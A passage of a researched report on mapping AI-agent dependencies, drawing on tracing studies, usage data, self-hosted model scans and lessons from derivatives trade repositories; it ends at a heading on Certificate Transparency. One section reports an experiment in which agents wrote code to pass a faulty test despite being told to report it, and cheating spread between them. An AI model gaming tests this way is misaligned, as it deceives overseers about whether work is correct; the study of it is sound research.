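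Meta's graph also changed constantly. Over 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared and 89.7% of them later disappeared. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning platform, but even among the ordinary services only 40% existed for the whole period. A map that companies updated once a year would miss many of these changes.

Services don't make the same calls every time, so an analyst who watched only a few tasks would probably miss some of their dependencies. Huye and colleagues looked at which combinations of other services each service called. One combination was usually the most common, but on average only 27% of the functions that a service ever called appeared in more than half of its combinations, so most of its dependencies were occasional.

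The Meta researchers drew their graph from daily logs of which services existed and which called which. Those logs took up 17 megabytes for the whole 22 months. The traces, which they studied separately, took up 4.6 terabytes for a sample from a single day, more than 200,000 times as much. A map of dependencies therefore takes far less storage than the traces that an accident investigator needs.

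The traces were also incomplete because limits on data volume stopped some recording early, some records went missing, and some services had no tracing code. In traces of the system that ranks items such as posts in a user's feed, 80% of the paths that reached a third level broke off there. Most of that system's traces were too short to be affected, but the losses fell mainly on the deeper calls, where an analyst would look for indirect dependencies.

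Luo and Xu (2021), in *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance*, studied microservices at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and found that the calls behind a request usually formed something like a tree. A few of these trees were far larger than the rest, and many microservices were "hot-spots". Alibaba also released raw data, 20 million traces from 12 hours in 2021, and other researchers began to build on it.

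Three years later, *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) tested how reliable the data were. It found at least one inconsistency in 99.48% of the 2021 traces. Many were harmless, such as a call recorded once instead of twice. But only 58.32% of the traces could pass as complete without repair. Some records had been lost, and some programs had given several calls the same number.

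The researchers could repair many of the rest because Alibaba's call numbers show each call's place in the tree. Call 0.2 leads to 0.2.1, which leads to 0.2.1.1. If the data show A calling B as 0.2 and C calling D as 0.2.1.1, then the missing call, 0.2.1, must be from B to C. Such repairs raised the share that was complete to 83.82%. In a sample of Alibaba's 2022 data, which were cleaner to begin with, the share rose from 86.42% to 98.6%. W3C's traceparent header wouldn't allow such repairs, because its parent IDs are random numbers that don't encode a call's position.

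Lost records do less harm to a map of dependencies than to an investigation. If one trace lacks the call from B to C, thousands of others probably contain it, and the analyst needs to see it only once to map the dependency. Random losses therefore matter little for common dependencies, but losses that always occur in the same place, like those at Meta's third level, could remove a dependency from the map.

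### What call records have shown about AI

The largest published study of AI calls, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The records covered more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. Each record gave the time, the model, the provider, the token counts and details such as whether the model had called a tool. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had no access to the text of requests or replies.

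Even these bare records revealed a lot about concentration. For most of the period, Anthropic's models received over 60% of customers' spending on programming, so a flaw in Claude could have affected much of the coding work that passed through OpenRouter. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, grew to about a third of all tokens. Chinese open-weight models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

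OpenRouter records the model and the provider separately, which avoids the confusion between Amazon and Anthropic that OpenTelemetry's provider name can cause. The study also distinguishes requests that offered the model a tool from those where it used one.

The data still can't show how exposed any one company is. A customer that sends a tenth of its work through OpenRouter may send the rest straight to OpenAI, and OpenRouter would have no record of that. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models on their own machines, where no central service records the use. Customers who choose a service that makes switching easy also probably switch more than others do. OpenRouter is itself a shared dependency for customers who rely on it to reach their fallback.

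The figures have also aged quickly, so the 2025 shares are not a reliable guide to who depends on whom now. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a 2026 market research estimate, puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month and reports that the volume going to Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August.

In a 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues linked each platform request to the one it followed, producing a graph for every session. The median graph was two requests deep, but the deepest 1% had chains of 208 or more. These graphs show how one platform's agents work, and their nodes are requests rather than companies.

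Microsoft's records show how hard pooling could be, since even services within one company record activity differently. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 121 million calls from four Microsoft 365 services. The coding service logged tool use and other events instead of model calls, and its token counts were running totals for the session. Another service had a field for the number of conversation turns but left it empty. Adding up the rows from all four services would give a meaningless number.

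For tools, the best evidence is indirect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for use through MCP. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by sending an email or a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of use. The paper estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of the tools. However, an agent may never call a downloaded tool, and a company might download a tool once and call it a million times.

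Researchers without access to a platform can record their own agents. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published about 430,000 tool calls from their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The data help engineers make agents faster, but they cover only one group of colleagues.

### Cheating that spread from agent to agent

The graphs so far show problems that start at a supplier, but agents can also pass problems to each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models the two separately. A shared AI model creates a risk of loss that a company can't reduce by running more agents on it, while contagion depends on how the agents are connected.

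An experiment at Harvard Business School shows how much the connections can matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code.

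On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so a map of suppliers would have shown the same exposure for every agent. Identifying the agents most at risk would have required a map of who could see whose work.

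Cheating neighbours weren't assigned at random after the first round, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied each other. Vaid's smaller controlled experiments make copying the likely explanation. For GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

The model's supplier also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An analyst would therefore want to know both which model an agent runs on and whose work it reads. Warnings also reduced cheating. When the honest agents in the networks posted them, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

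These percentages can't be assumed to hold for booking agents. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

The experiment shows that a graph made from calls can miss influence between agents. Vaid's agents influenced each other through a file that listed their neighbours' code, without calling each other. If the agency's agent and a hotel's agent both used a shared file of travel advice, their traces might show that both companies read from it. To draw an arrow from one agent to the other, the analyst would also need to know who wrote each entry.

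## Which agents and links would the records miss?

A map built from pooled records can include a call only if one of the companies involved recorded it and shared the record. Some calls leave no record. For others, the company with the record may not share it, or the record may be wrong.

### Agents that run on their owner's computer

Suppose a small hotel runs its booking agent on an open-weight model installed on its own computer. The agent's calls to the model never leave that computer, so no model provider sees them. The company that made the model may not know that the hotel uses it.

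Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to the internet, on purpose or by accident. It has no built-in password check, so anyone can then ask the server which models it has.

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS security researchers working with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 48% advertised that they could call tools, which an agent needs to do, but a server with this ability isn't necessarily running an agent. The total is also a poor guide to how many servers were online at once, because 36% of them appeared in the scans only once.

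Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, give a better idea of the number at any one time. They scanned all IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type of internet address, every day for a year and asked each server that replied for its models and software version. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only about 13,250 on an average day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Since a rented server can get a new address when it restarts, the yearly total may count some servers several times.

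Other methods give very different numbers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a search engine for internet hosts and counted 320,102 services as of 20 April 2025. The total includes dashboards and programming notebooks, some of which may not run a model, but 155,423 of the services were Ollama. Five days later, Xu and colleagues recorded their highest daily count of the year, 16,821. The search engine may have kept entries for servers that had since gone offline. Xu and colleagues counted only servers that answered on the day, so their figure is the safer guide to how many exposed servers were running.

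That count still misses some self-hosted models. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier count that covered every port, found 10,600 servers, over a quarter of them on other ports. More importantly, no scan can find a server behind a firewall, where security experts recommend putting it. If the hotel has followed that advice, its server won't be in any of these counts. The scans therefore give a minimum number of Ollama servers but can't put an upper limit on the number of self-hosted models.

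### What self-hosting does to the map

Leaving the hotel out of ModelCo's records is correct for studying outages, because the hotel doesn't use ModelCo's servers. It can keep working when they fail, unless another supplier it needs depends on them.

SentinelLABS found that the servers were scattered over thousands of networks, but the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, were the most common however it counted. One compression format appeared on 48% of the servers. A flaw in how software handles this format could affect a large share of them at once, and a map made from model providers' records would not show that shared risk.

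The hotel's other suppliers can still see parts of what its agent does. The payment company has a record of each payment, though not of the model behind it. If the hotel rents a server, the host knows about the rental. Chan and colleagues' proposal for hosts to watch for very large deployments wouldn't catch this agent, which uses too little computing power to stand out.

However, hosts could check their own networks for open model servers. Xu and colleagues found that ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of all their observations, so those companies could reach nearly half of the exposed servers. Looking for an open port reveals fairly little about a customer, but inspecting what customers run would reveal far more, and Chan and colleagues warn that a host with poor security could leak that information. Neither check works for a computer in a back office. SentinelLABS couldn't classify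 the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

### Suppliers that stay out of the pool

The travel agency's trace stops at the airline. If the airline doesn't report, the analyst can see that the agency depends on the airline but can't see what the airline depends on.

When some companies don't report, longer chains of calls are more likely to be missing from the map. Suppose 60% of companies report, chosen at random, and each records only the calls it makes. A direct dependency then has a 60% chance of appearing. A chain of two calls, from the agency to the airline and from the airline to ModelCo, appears in full only if both the agency and the airline report, which has a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance. For a chain of three calls, the chance is about 22%.

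Model providers could fill many of these gaps by sharing lists of their business customers. If ModelCo shared its list, the analyst would know that the airline uses ModelCo even if the airline reported nothing. The chance of seeing the two-call chain would rise from 36% to 60%, and the three-call chain from 22% to 36%. Lists from a few large providers could therefore add as many links as reports from thousands of their customers.

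But the list wouldn't show what the airline uses ModelCo for, and an airline that reaches ModelCo's model through a cloud company would appear on that company's list instead. ModelCo would also have to disclose who its customers are, which it may consider a trade secret.

PayCo and other tool providers could share similar lists. These would be especially useful for self-hosted agents, since an agent that runs on the hotel's own model still has to use someone else's payment system.

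### Software that keeps no usable records

Some companies would be willing to share traces but don't have any. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examined Agentverse, a platform for hosting and finding agents, with more than 36,000 in its registry. Each agent had a cryptographic identity that others could verify, but in early 2026 the platform had no OpenTelemetry-compatible tracing and kept only recent log entries. An investigator who arrived a few months after an incident might have been able to identify the agent but not to learn from the platform what it had done. The platform was changing quickly, so this may no longer be true.

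A company can fill some of these gaps by recording an agent from outside. The usual technology for this is eBPF, which lets small monitoring programs run safely inside the core of the Linux operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a research system that uses eBPF to capture an agent's encrypted messages and its actions on the machine. An engineer could use it to compare the instructions the agent received from its model with what the agent did.

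OpenTelemetry's Linux monitoring tool, released as version 1.0 in October 2026, also uses eBPF and is intended for everyday use. OpenTelemetry says it recognises calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, as well as tool calls through MCP. It also recognises calls to Ollama, so the hotel could use it to record the model calls that no outsider sees. The travel agency could use it on a program it had bought and couldn't modify. New Relic, which sells a similar monitoring service, suggests using it to find programs that nobody in the company knew were calling a model.

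This kind of recording has several costs and limits:

- **Access:** The OpenTelemetry tool needs full control of the machine or a set of special privileges. It can also capture what programs send over encrypted connections, so the company has to protect the results as carefully as the original messages.
- **Coverage:** It works only on fairly recent versions of Linux, and someone has to install it. The hotel's computer may run Windows.
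- **Meaning:** Like other records made from outside, its traces may not show why a program made a call.
- **Unfamiliar providers:** New Relic's service doesn't report calls to providers it doesn't support as AI activity. A map based on such data would tend to overstate the share of the well-known providers.

The tool would give the agency a fuller record of its own calls, but the trace would usually still end at the airline. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* explains that the tool can attach trace IDs to encrypted web requests only when the receiving service also runs it, and that intermediaries on the network can interfere. OpenTelemetry also leaves this function off by default.

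Companies that do have traces may use different field names, because OpenTelemetry's conventions have a rival scheme called OpenInference. Phoenix, a monitoring tool, has automatically converted OpenTelemetry's names to OpenInference's since May 2026, according to Arize's *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion* (2026). Datadog accepts either scheme, according to its *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation*. Mismatched names are therefore probably the easiest of these problems to fix, although a converter can't add a provider name that the original software never recorded.

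### Agents that look like people

If a customer's agent buys a ticket through the customer's own browser, the visit may look ordinary to the airline. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index made such visits from home or local IP addresses. SentinelLABS notes that websites generally treat home IP addresses as belonging to people.

This can hide a large exposure. Suppose that 30% of the airline's online sales come through such agents, all running on ModelCo's model. An outage at ModelCo could then cost the airline up to 30% of its online sales, even if the airline had no contract with ModelCo. The airline's records would show only that fewer people were buying tickets.

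The airline could roughly estimate its exposure by checking whether sales usually fall when a large model provider has an outage. It wouldn't need to identify any customers, but it would need data from several outages to separate the effect from normal variation. The companies that offer the browser agents could give a more direct answer, since they can count their agents' visits to the airline's website. They would have to share only totals, because the underlying records amount to their users' browsing histories.

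Chan and colleagues also discuss tests that distinguish agents from people, and identity checks for risky actions, like those banks already perform. Such tests may stop working as agents improve, and identity checks inconvenience honest customers and take away some of their privacy. They suggest looking for ways for people to prove they are human without revealing their names. They also expect many operators to prefer an interface designed for agents because it is easier to use than a website. An airline that offered a good one could therefore see some of this traffic without relying on tests or identity checks.

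Operators who hide their agents to commit fraud won't join a voluntary scheme, though banks, hosts and the police may each find some evidence about them. Their absence from the records matters more for catching criminals than for mapping dependencies, since a legitimate travel agency has little reason to hide its agent from its payment company.

### Records that are wrong or altered

Many agents keep their logs in ordinary files, which are easy to change. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four popular open-source agents that run on the user's own machine. In three of them, including one designed mainly for security, an attacker with no direct access to the machine could tamper with the log. The researchers allowed up to three attempts per attack and used the recommended settings where possible, as a typical user would. The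 results may not apply to agents hosted by large companies, which may have better protection.

Pirch and colleagues used eBPF to watch each agent from the operating system, rather than relying on the agents' logs, to determine whether an attack had worked. A company can do the same and use the outside record to expose false entries in an agent's own log. Pirch and colleagues also recommend that only the core software be able to write to the log, and that the log be kept in storage that prevents changes or makes them detectable.

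None of this stops a company from falsifying its own records, since it controls the whole machine. The best check is a record held by someone else. If the agency reports 600 payments through PayCo in a month and PayCo counts 900, an auditor knows the difference needs explaining without reading any messages. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed attempts that only PayCo counts.

### How far off could an estimate be?

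Missing records do the most harm when the companies that report differ from those that don't. This is likely with AI agents, because monitoring tools tend to support the large providers and self-hosted models are easy to miss. Even when a company collects traces, the missing records can be concentrated in one part of them, as they were in the deeper calls at Meta.

Suppose 1,000 travel companies run agents, and 500 of them use ModelCo. Overall, 60% of the companies report. If p is ModelCo's true share, a is the fraction of its customers that report, and b is the fraction of the other companies that report, then its share among the reporting companies is:

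```text
estimated share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)
```

The table shows how the estimate changes as reporting becomes more lopsided. ModelCo's true share is 50% in every row.

| ModelCo's customers that report | Other companies that report | Estimated share | Range that the reports can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 35% to 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 40% to 80% |
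| 90% | 30% | 75% | 45% to 85% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% | 50% to 90% |

An analyst who assumed the reporting companies were typical could therefore be wrong by up to 33 percentage points in this example. The analyst also can't tell which row is correct, because the reports don't include the first two columns.

The last column assumes nothing about the silent companies. In the middle row, 400 companies report that they use ModelCo, 200 report that they don't, and 400 say nothing. If none of the silent 400 use ModelCo, its share is 40%. If all of them do, it is 80%. When a fraction r of companies report and ModelCo's share among them is s, the limits are:

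```text
lowest possible share  = r·s
highest possible share = r·s + (1 − r)
```

The range is always as wide as the share of companies that don't report, here 40 percentage points. More detailed traces from the 600 companies that do report wouldn't narrow it.

A small survey would help much more. In the middle row, 100 of the silent 400 use ModelCo. Suppose the analyst picks 100 of the 400 at random and asks each which provider it uses. If they all answer correctly, 25 will name ModelCo, give or take eight. That puts ModelCo's overall share at roughly 47% to 53%. But if only half of them answer, and nothing is known about the rest, the range widens again to at least 20 points. Companies may also answer incorrectly because they don't know what their software runs on.

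ModelCo could settle the question by counting its customers in the travel industry, if it could identify them all, including those that reach its model through a cloud company. But the silent companies might handle most of the industry's bookings, so ModelCo's share of bookings could be far outside the range for its share of companies.

All of these figures also depend on the analyst knowing that there are 1,000 companies. If another 500 ran agents on their own models and nobody had counted them, ModelCo's true share would be 500 out of 1,500, or 33%, which is below the 40% minimum in the middle row.

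## What did derivatives trade repositories achieve after 2008?

If a law made every travel company report which model provider it uses, few gaps would be left to distort the map. Financial regulators took this approach with derivatives after the 2008 crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a fuel price or whether a company goes bankrupt. In the US and the EU, firms now have to report their derivatives to a trade repository, a central database that supervisors can read.

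### What nobody knew in September 2008

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer, to keep it from failing too. Both companies had traded large numbers of derivatives "over the counter", meaning directly with banks and funds rather than on an exchange. Each bank knew its own contracts with Lehman, but not how much its other trading partners stood to lose. The authorities didn't know either, but had to make critical decisions anyway, according to a research summary on the European Central Bank's website.

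Much of the fear concerned credit default swaps. The buyer of one pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. AIG had sold banks this kind of protection on mortgage-backed investments. Lehman was a party to many swaps, and other firms had bought and sold protection against Lehman's own default.

DTCC, a company that processes trades for the financial industry, had opened a central registry of credit default swaps, the Trade Information Warehouse, in November 2006. A fairly good record therefore already existed when, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, rumours suggested that sellers of protection against Lehman's default might owe more than $400 billion.

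| Figure for swaps on Lehman | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Over $400 billion | What sellers might owe after netting |
| Registered in the Warehouse | $72 billion | Face value of the contracts |
| DTCC's estimate, October 2008 | About $6 billion | Expected payments after netting |
| Settled on 21 October 2008 | About $5.2 billion | Actual payments after netting |

The last three figures come from DTCC's own statements, reproduced in Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*, Naked Capitalism's *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* (2008) and Finextra's *DTCC completes Lehman Brothers credit event processing*.

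The registered sum was about 14 times the settled one, mainly because most firms had both bought and sold protection. Suppose bank A sold $100 million of protection to bank B, B sold $100 million to bank C, and C sold $95 million to A. The contracts add up to $295 million. If all three pay out in full, B receives as much as it owes, A loses $5 million and C gains $5 million, so one $5 million payment from A to C settles everything. The gap was similarly large across the eight defaults, including Lehman's, that DTCC's *Trade Information Warehouse* covers from October and November 2008. Contracts worth $196 billion led to net payments of $12 billion.

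The larger figure still matters because netting works only if everyone can pay. If C had also gone bankrupt, A would have owed B the full $100 million and might have received little from C. The Warehouse's $72 billion figure covered only bets on Lehman's default, not the losses of firms that had Lehman as a trading partner. DTCC helped those firms remove more than 300,000 contract positions with Lehman from the registry.

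### The G20 and the new laws

In September 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories. O'Malia (2013), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US derivatives regulator, traced many of the American reforms to that meeting. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the CFTC began to require reports on the main types of swap around the start of 2013. The EU adopted the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in 2012, and firms began reporting under it in early 2014.

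Suppose the airline in the Lisbon example agrees a fuel swap with a bank. If the price of jet fuel rises, the bank pays the airline the difference, and if it falls, the airline pays the bank. The report that EMIR requires on the swap describes the two parties, the type of contract, the end date and the notional value, which is the amount used to calculate payments. Later reports update the contract's value and the collateral the parties have exchanged.

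Three kinds of code make reports from different firms comparable.

| Code | Identifies | In the fuel swap |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier (LEI) | A firm | The airline has the same 20-character code in every bank's reports, however the bank spells its name |
| Unique trade identifier (UTI) | One contract | The bank and the airline put the same code in their reports, so a repository can pair them |
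| Unique product identifier (UPI) | A type of derivative | Similar fuel swaps have the same code, so an analyst can add them up |

The parties have to report a contract by the end of the next business day after they agree, change or end it. They can pay someone else to file the report but normally remain responsible for it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, gives figures for 2025 in its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). EU repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day that year, and the file of open contracts had about 35 million entries.

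### One report or two?

In the US, usually only one party to a swap reports it, typically the dealer. The EU generally requires both parties to report. The repository first pairs the two reports by their trade identifier and then checks whether the details match. If a bank reports a notional of €10 million and the airline on the other side of the swap reports €100 million, the repository can't tell which is right, but it can ask both to check. If the airline forgets to report, the bank's report has no match, which reveals the omission. If only the bank had to report, nobody could detect either mistake from the reports alone.

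Requiring two reports doesn't help if both firms fail to file or make the same mistake. It also costs more, because the firms have to agree on the identifier, investigate every mismatch and send corrections.

### Records that were hard to use

In March 2013, a few months after US reporting began, O'Malia said that the data were "not usable" in their current form. Compliance Week's *Big data is the commission's biggest problem* reports that CFTC staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data, even though this trader in JPMorgan's London office had taken positions that cost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012. The OTC Space's *CFTC drowning in new data, O'Malia says* (2013) reports that none of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing. O'Malia blamed the agency's lack of computing capacity and its haste in writing the rules, which did not specify a data format.

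A year later, O'Malia said in a speech that the agency still couldn't use the data to measure exposures (WatersTechnology, *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap Data*). Its staff opened swap records one at a time and needed two full-time economists to produce a weekly summary, according to WatersTechnology's *Who Watches?*.

Part of the problem was that the data were spread across several repositories. *Solving the Big Problem with Big Data* (Hyde, 2014) describes how CFTC staff had to log in to each repository's website, request a report and scroll through its columns. A firm with positions reported to several repositories could look smaller in each than it was overall.

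The Dodd-Frank Act also made it harder to share data between countries. Before a US repository could give data to a foreign regulator, the regulator had to agree to cover the legal costs of any lawsuit over the data. Many public authorities had no power to make such a promise. Congress repealed the clause in December 2015, more than five years after passing it.

In the EU, only 40% of swaps had matching reports from both sides, according to figures that ESMA released after a freedom of information request. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes this as better than some people had feared. For the rest, a supervisor had either two versions of the same contract or only one side's report. ESMA later acknowledged that poor data hampered regulators' efforts to assess risk and set up 19 tests to track the problem, according to Global Trading's *ESMA*.

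Revised EU rules took effect in April 2024, introducing a common file format and the product identifier. The change initially led repositories to reject about 20% of submissions for errors in individual fields, but that rate fell to between 1% and 2.5% within a year, according to A-Team Insight. ESMA's latest data quality report, from May 2026, shows how much the accepted records had improved by late 2025.

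| Share of records with the problem | Mid-2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other party | About 30% | About 10% to 12% |
| Out-of-date valuation | 25% | Under 5% |
| Blank or implausible end date | About 11% | About 2% |

Missing valuations were slower to improve, peaking at over 25% in the second quarter of 2025 and remaining at about 10% late in the year. Paired reports can still differ, so the first row can't be compared directly with the old matching rate of 40%.

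Some of the improvement may have come from supervisors contacting firms about specific errors. ESMA asked national regulators to raise 228 problems with 86 reporting firms. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. ESMA largely credits the follow-up, although data quality was already improving generally and there was no comparison group. Fines probably had less effect. In 2024, national authorities issued only two penalties for breaking the EMIR reporting rule, totalling €90,000.

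### What supervisors learned from the data

Even imperfect records gave authorities a much better view than they had in 2008. *Shedding light on dark markets* (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016) was the first published analysis of the EU-wide data. Abad and colleagues had to clean the records before using them, and they compared the results with an older survey by the Bank for International Settlements. A survey can estimate the size of the market, but contract-level reports also show who trades with whom, so they could map the network of interest rate swaps, with firms as nodes and their open contracts as links. Two years later, ESMA used the reports to put the notional value of the EU derivatives market at €660 trillion, according to Markets Media's *ESMA values EU derivatives market at €660 trillion*. As with the Lehman swaps, the amount at risk would have been far smaller.

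The collapse of Archegos in March 2021 was a harder test. Archegos managed one family's money and had bet heavily on a few companies' shares through derivatives with several banks. The banks held the shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos. When the share prices fell, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. The banks sold the shares, and the losses came to more than $10 billion. Each bank knew how much business it did with Archegos but not how much the others did.

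ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) shows that an analyst with the EMIR data could have followed Archegos's exposures as they rose steeply. But ESMA published this 14 months after the collapse, when it knew which firm to look for. Spotting Archegos beforehand would have meant picking it out from thousands of firms. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* points out that only supervisors could see reports on individual firms, so the banks couldn't have looked either. Risk managers quoted there doubted that the data would prevent a repeat. And because Archegos was a US firm dealing with banks from several countries, any single authority's records may have missed some of its positions. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* argues that spotting such risks requires access to data across borders.

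A crisis among UK pension funds in September 2022 showed a different limit. Many of them had invested through "liability-driven" funds, which use derivatives and borrowed money to match pensions due decades later. When UK government bonds fell sharply, these funds had to provide more collateral. They sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

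Many of the funds were based in the EU, so ESMA had data on them. Its staff recalculated the value of the funds' interest rate swaps under a series of rate shocks and estimated how much extra collateral each shock would require. The derivatives reports alone weren't enough, so ESMA had to combine them with separate records of secured borrowing and of the funds themselves. It published part of the work in 2025, three years too late to help with the first shock, though the work was useful for preparing for another.

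Trade reports have sometimes been useful during a crisis. In the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, national authorities checked them almost daily to follow conditions in derivatives markets. Next-day reports were fast enough because authorities knew which market to watch and prices stayed volatile for months. But data quality is still a "significant impediment" to the ECB's monitoring of derivatives exposures, according to ESMA's 2026 report.

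### The EU reconsiders two-sided reporting

ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (July 2026) proposes merging three EU reporting systems, including EMIR, so that firms report each transaction only once. ESMA estimates that the three systems cost firms €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year, depending on how it scales up a small survey. It expects the merger to save 22% to 24% of that. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* gives the second half of 2031 as a possible start date.

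Two-sided reporting is among the three largest costs. ESMA considered abolishing it but decided against this because supervisors would lose an independent source for checking each trade. As a compromise, it wants the financial firm to report for both sides whenever it trades with a non-financial company. EMIR already has this rule for smaller non-financial companies, and the proposal would extend it to large ones, such as the airline with the fuel swap. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the firms that have to report but account for less than 10% of the trades, so the change would relieve many firms while affecting few records.

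For those trades, however, the second report would no longer be much of a check, because a bank that entered the wrong notional would enter it for both sides. ESMA would also stop repositories from comparing those reports. It would rely instead on the parties to exchange accurate information beforehand, and on a separate rule that already requires them to compare their portfolios.

The outcome is still open. Critics expect little benefit from the merger and think it would fit badly with one-sided reporting (Wilkes, 2026, *Report once*). A week later, Wilkes reported that the industry might get one-sided reporting after all (2026, *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting*).

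### Would a repository work for AI agents?

The Warehouse began without a G20 commitment or the Dodd-Frank Act behind it. It worked when Lehman collapsed partly because it covered one fairly standard product and already held the records people needed. A voluntary registry of the main model providers' business customers might work in a similar way. But a few large dealers handled most credit default swaps, whereas businesses that deploy agents range from airlines to small hotels, and many have little reason to join. Getting most of them to report would probably take a legal duty. No general duty of this kind exists for agents, although EU financial firms must keep registers of their technology suppliers. Experience with EMIR suggests that a duty gets firms to file reports long before those reports are reliable.

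Legal entity identifiers could carry over directly. The travel agency, the airline and ModelCo could all use them, which would solve the problem of matching company names across traces, though a small hotel might have to get one. The trade identifier roughly corresponds to a trace ID, and the product identifier to an agreed name for each model version. A repository would also need separate fields for the company that made the model and the company that serves it, because OpenTelemetry's provider name doesn't always distinguish the two. The CFTC's early trouble is a good reason to settle these fields before collecting any data.

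It is less clear what a company would report. The fuel swap is a single contract that may last for months, whereas the agency's agent calls ModelCo several times for each booking. A list of calls would leave out unused fallbacks, so it would be better to report the standing arrangement. The agency could report once that it uses ModelCo for all its bookings and has a second provider in reserve, and report again whenever that changed. Reports filed by the next business day would come far too late for responding to an outage like the ones in September 2026, but early enough for finding shared providers before an outage.

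Size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The parties to a swap agree on its notional value. This overstates what they could lose, but an analyst can add up notional values across swaps and, with current valuations, estimate the exposure. A model call has no notional value, and its price doesn't reflect what depends on it. The agency would have to estimate how much business it would lose without ModelCo, and another company might estimate this quite differently.

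Dependencies also don't cancel out the way derivatives do. A bank that has bought and sold the same amount of protection has little net exposure as long as everyone pays. But if the agency's agent and the airline's agent depend on each other, a failure of either one can stop both.

Two-sided checks would be harder too. The bank and the airline confirm the terms of their swap with each other, so their reports should match. The agency and the airline have no agreed record of what their agents exchanged, and may not count requests in the same way. The closest equivalent is the monthly usage bill ModelCo sends the agency, which an auditor could compare with the agency's report. This wouldn't work where neither side bills the other, as when the agency's agent asks the airline's agent for fares.

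Someone would also need access to the data. EMIR specifies which authorities can see which records. The EU's energy regulator, for instance, can see only derivatives based on energy or emission allowances. Agents are used in travel, banking, health care and many other industries, and no supervisor covers them all. If each industry's supervisor collected its own records, those on ModelCo's customers would be spread across several databases. CFTC staff had the same problem with swaps, which they had to look up one repository at a time.

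A supervisor with a complete map could ask ModelCo to prepare for an outage, but the agency still wouldn't know what the airline's agent runs on, just as Archegos's banks couldn't see each other's positions. The agency couldn't find this out from published totals either, although such totals were enough to end the Lehman rumour.

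## What does Certificate Transparency show about public logs?

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can read every entry, whereas only supervisors can read derivatives reports on individual firms.

When a customer opens the airline's website, the site sends the browser a certificate that links its web address to a public key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address, and the browser accepts the certificate if it trusts that authority. Normally, any of hundreds of authorities can issue a certificate for any website, so the airline is exposed to mistakes by authorities it has never dealt with.

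### The DigiNotar breach

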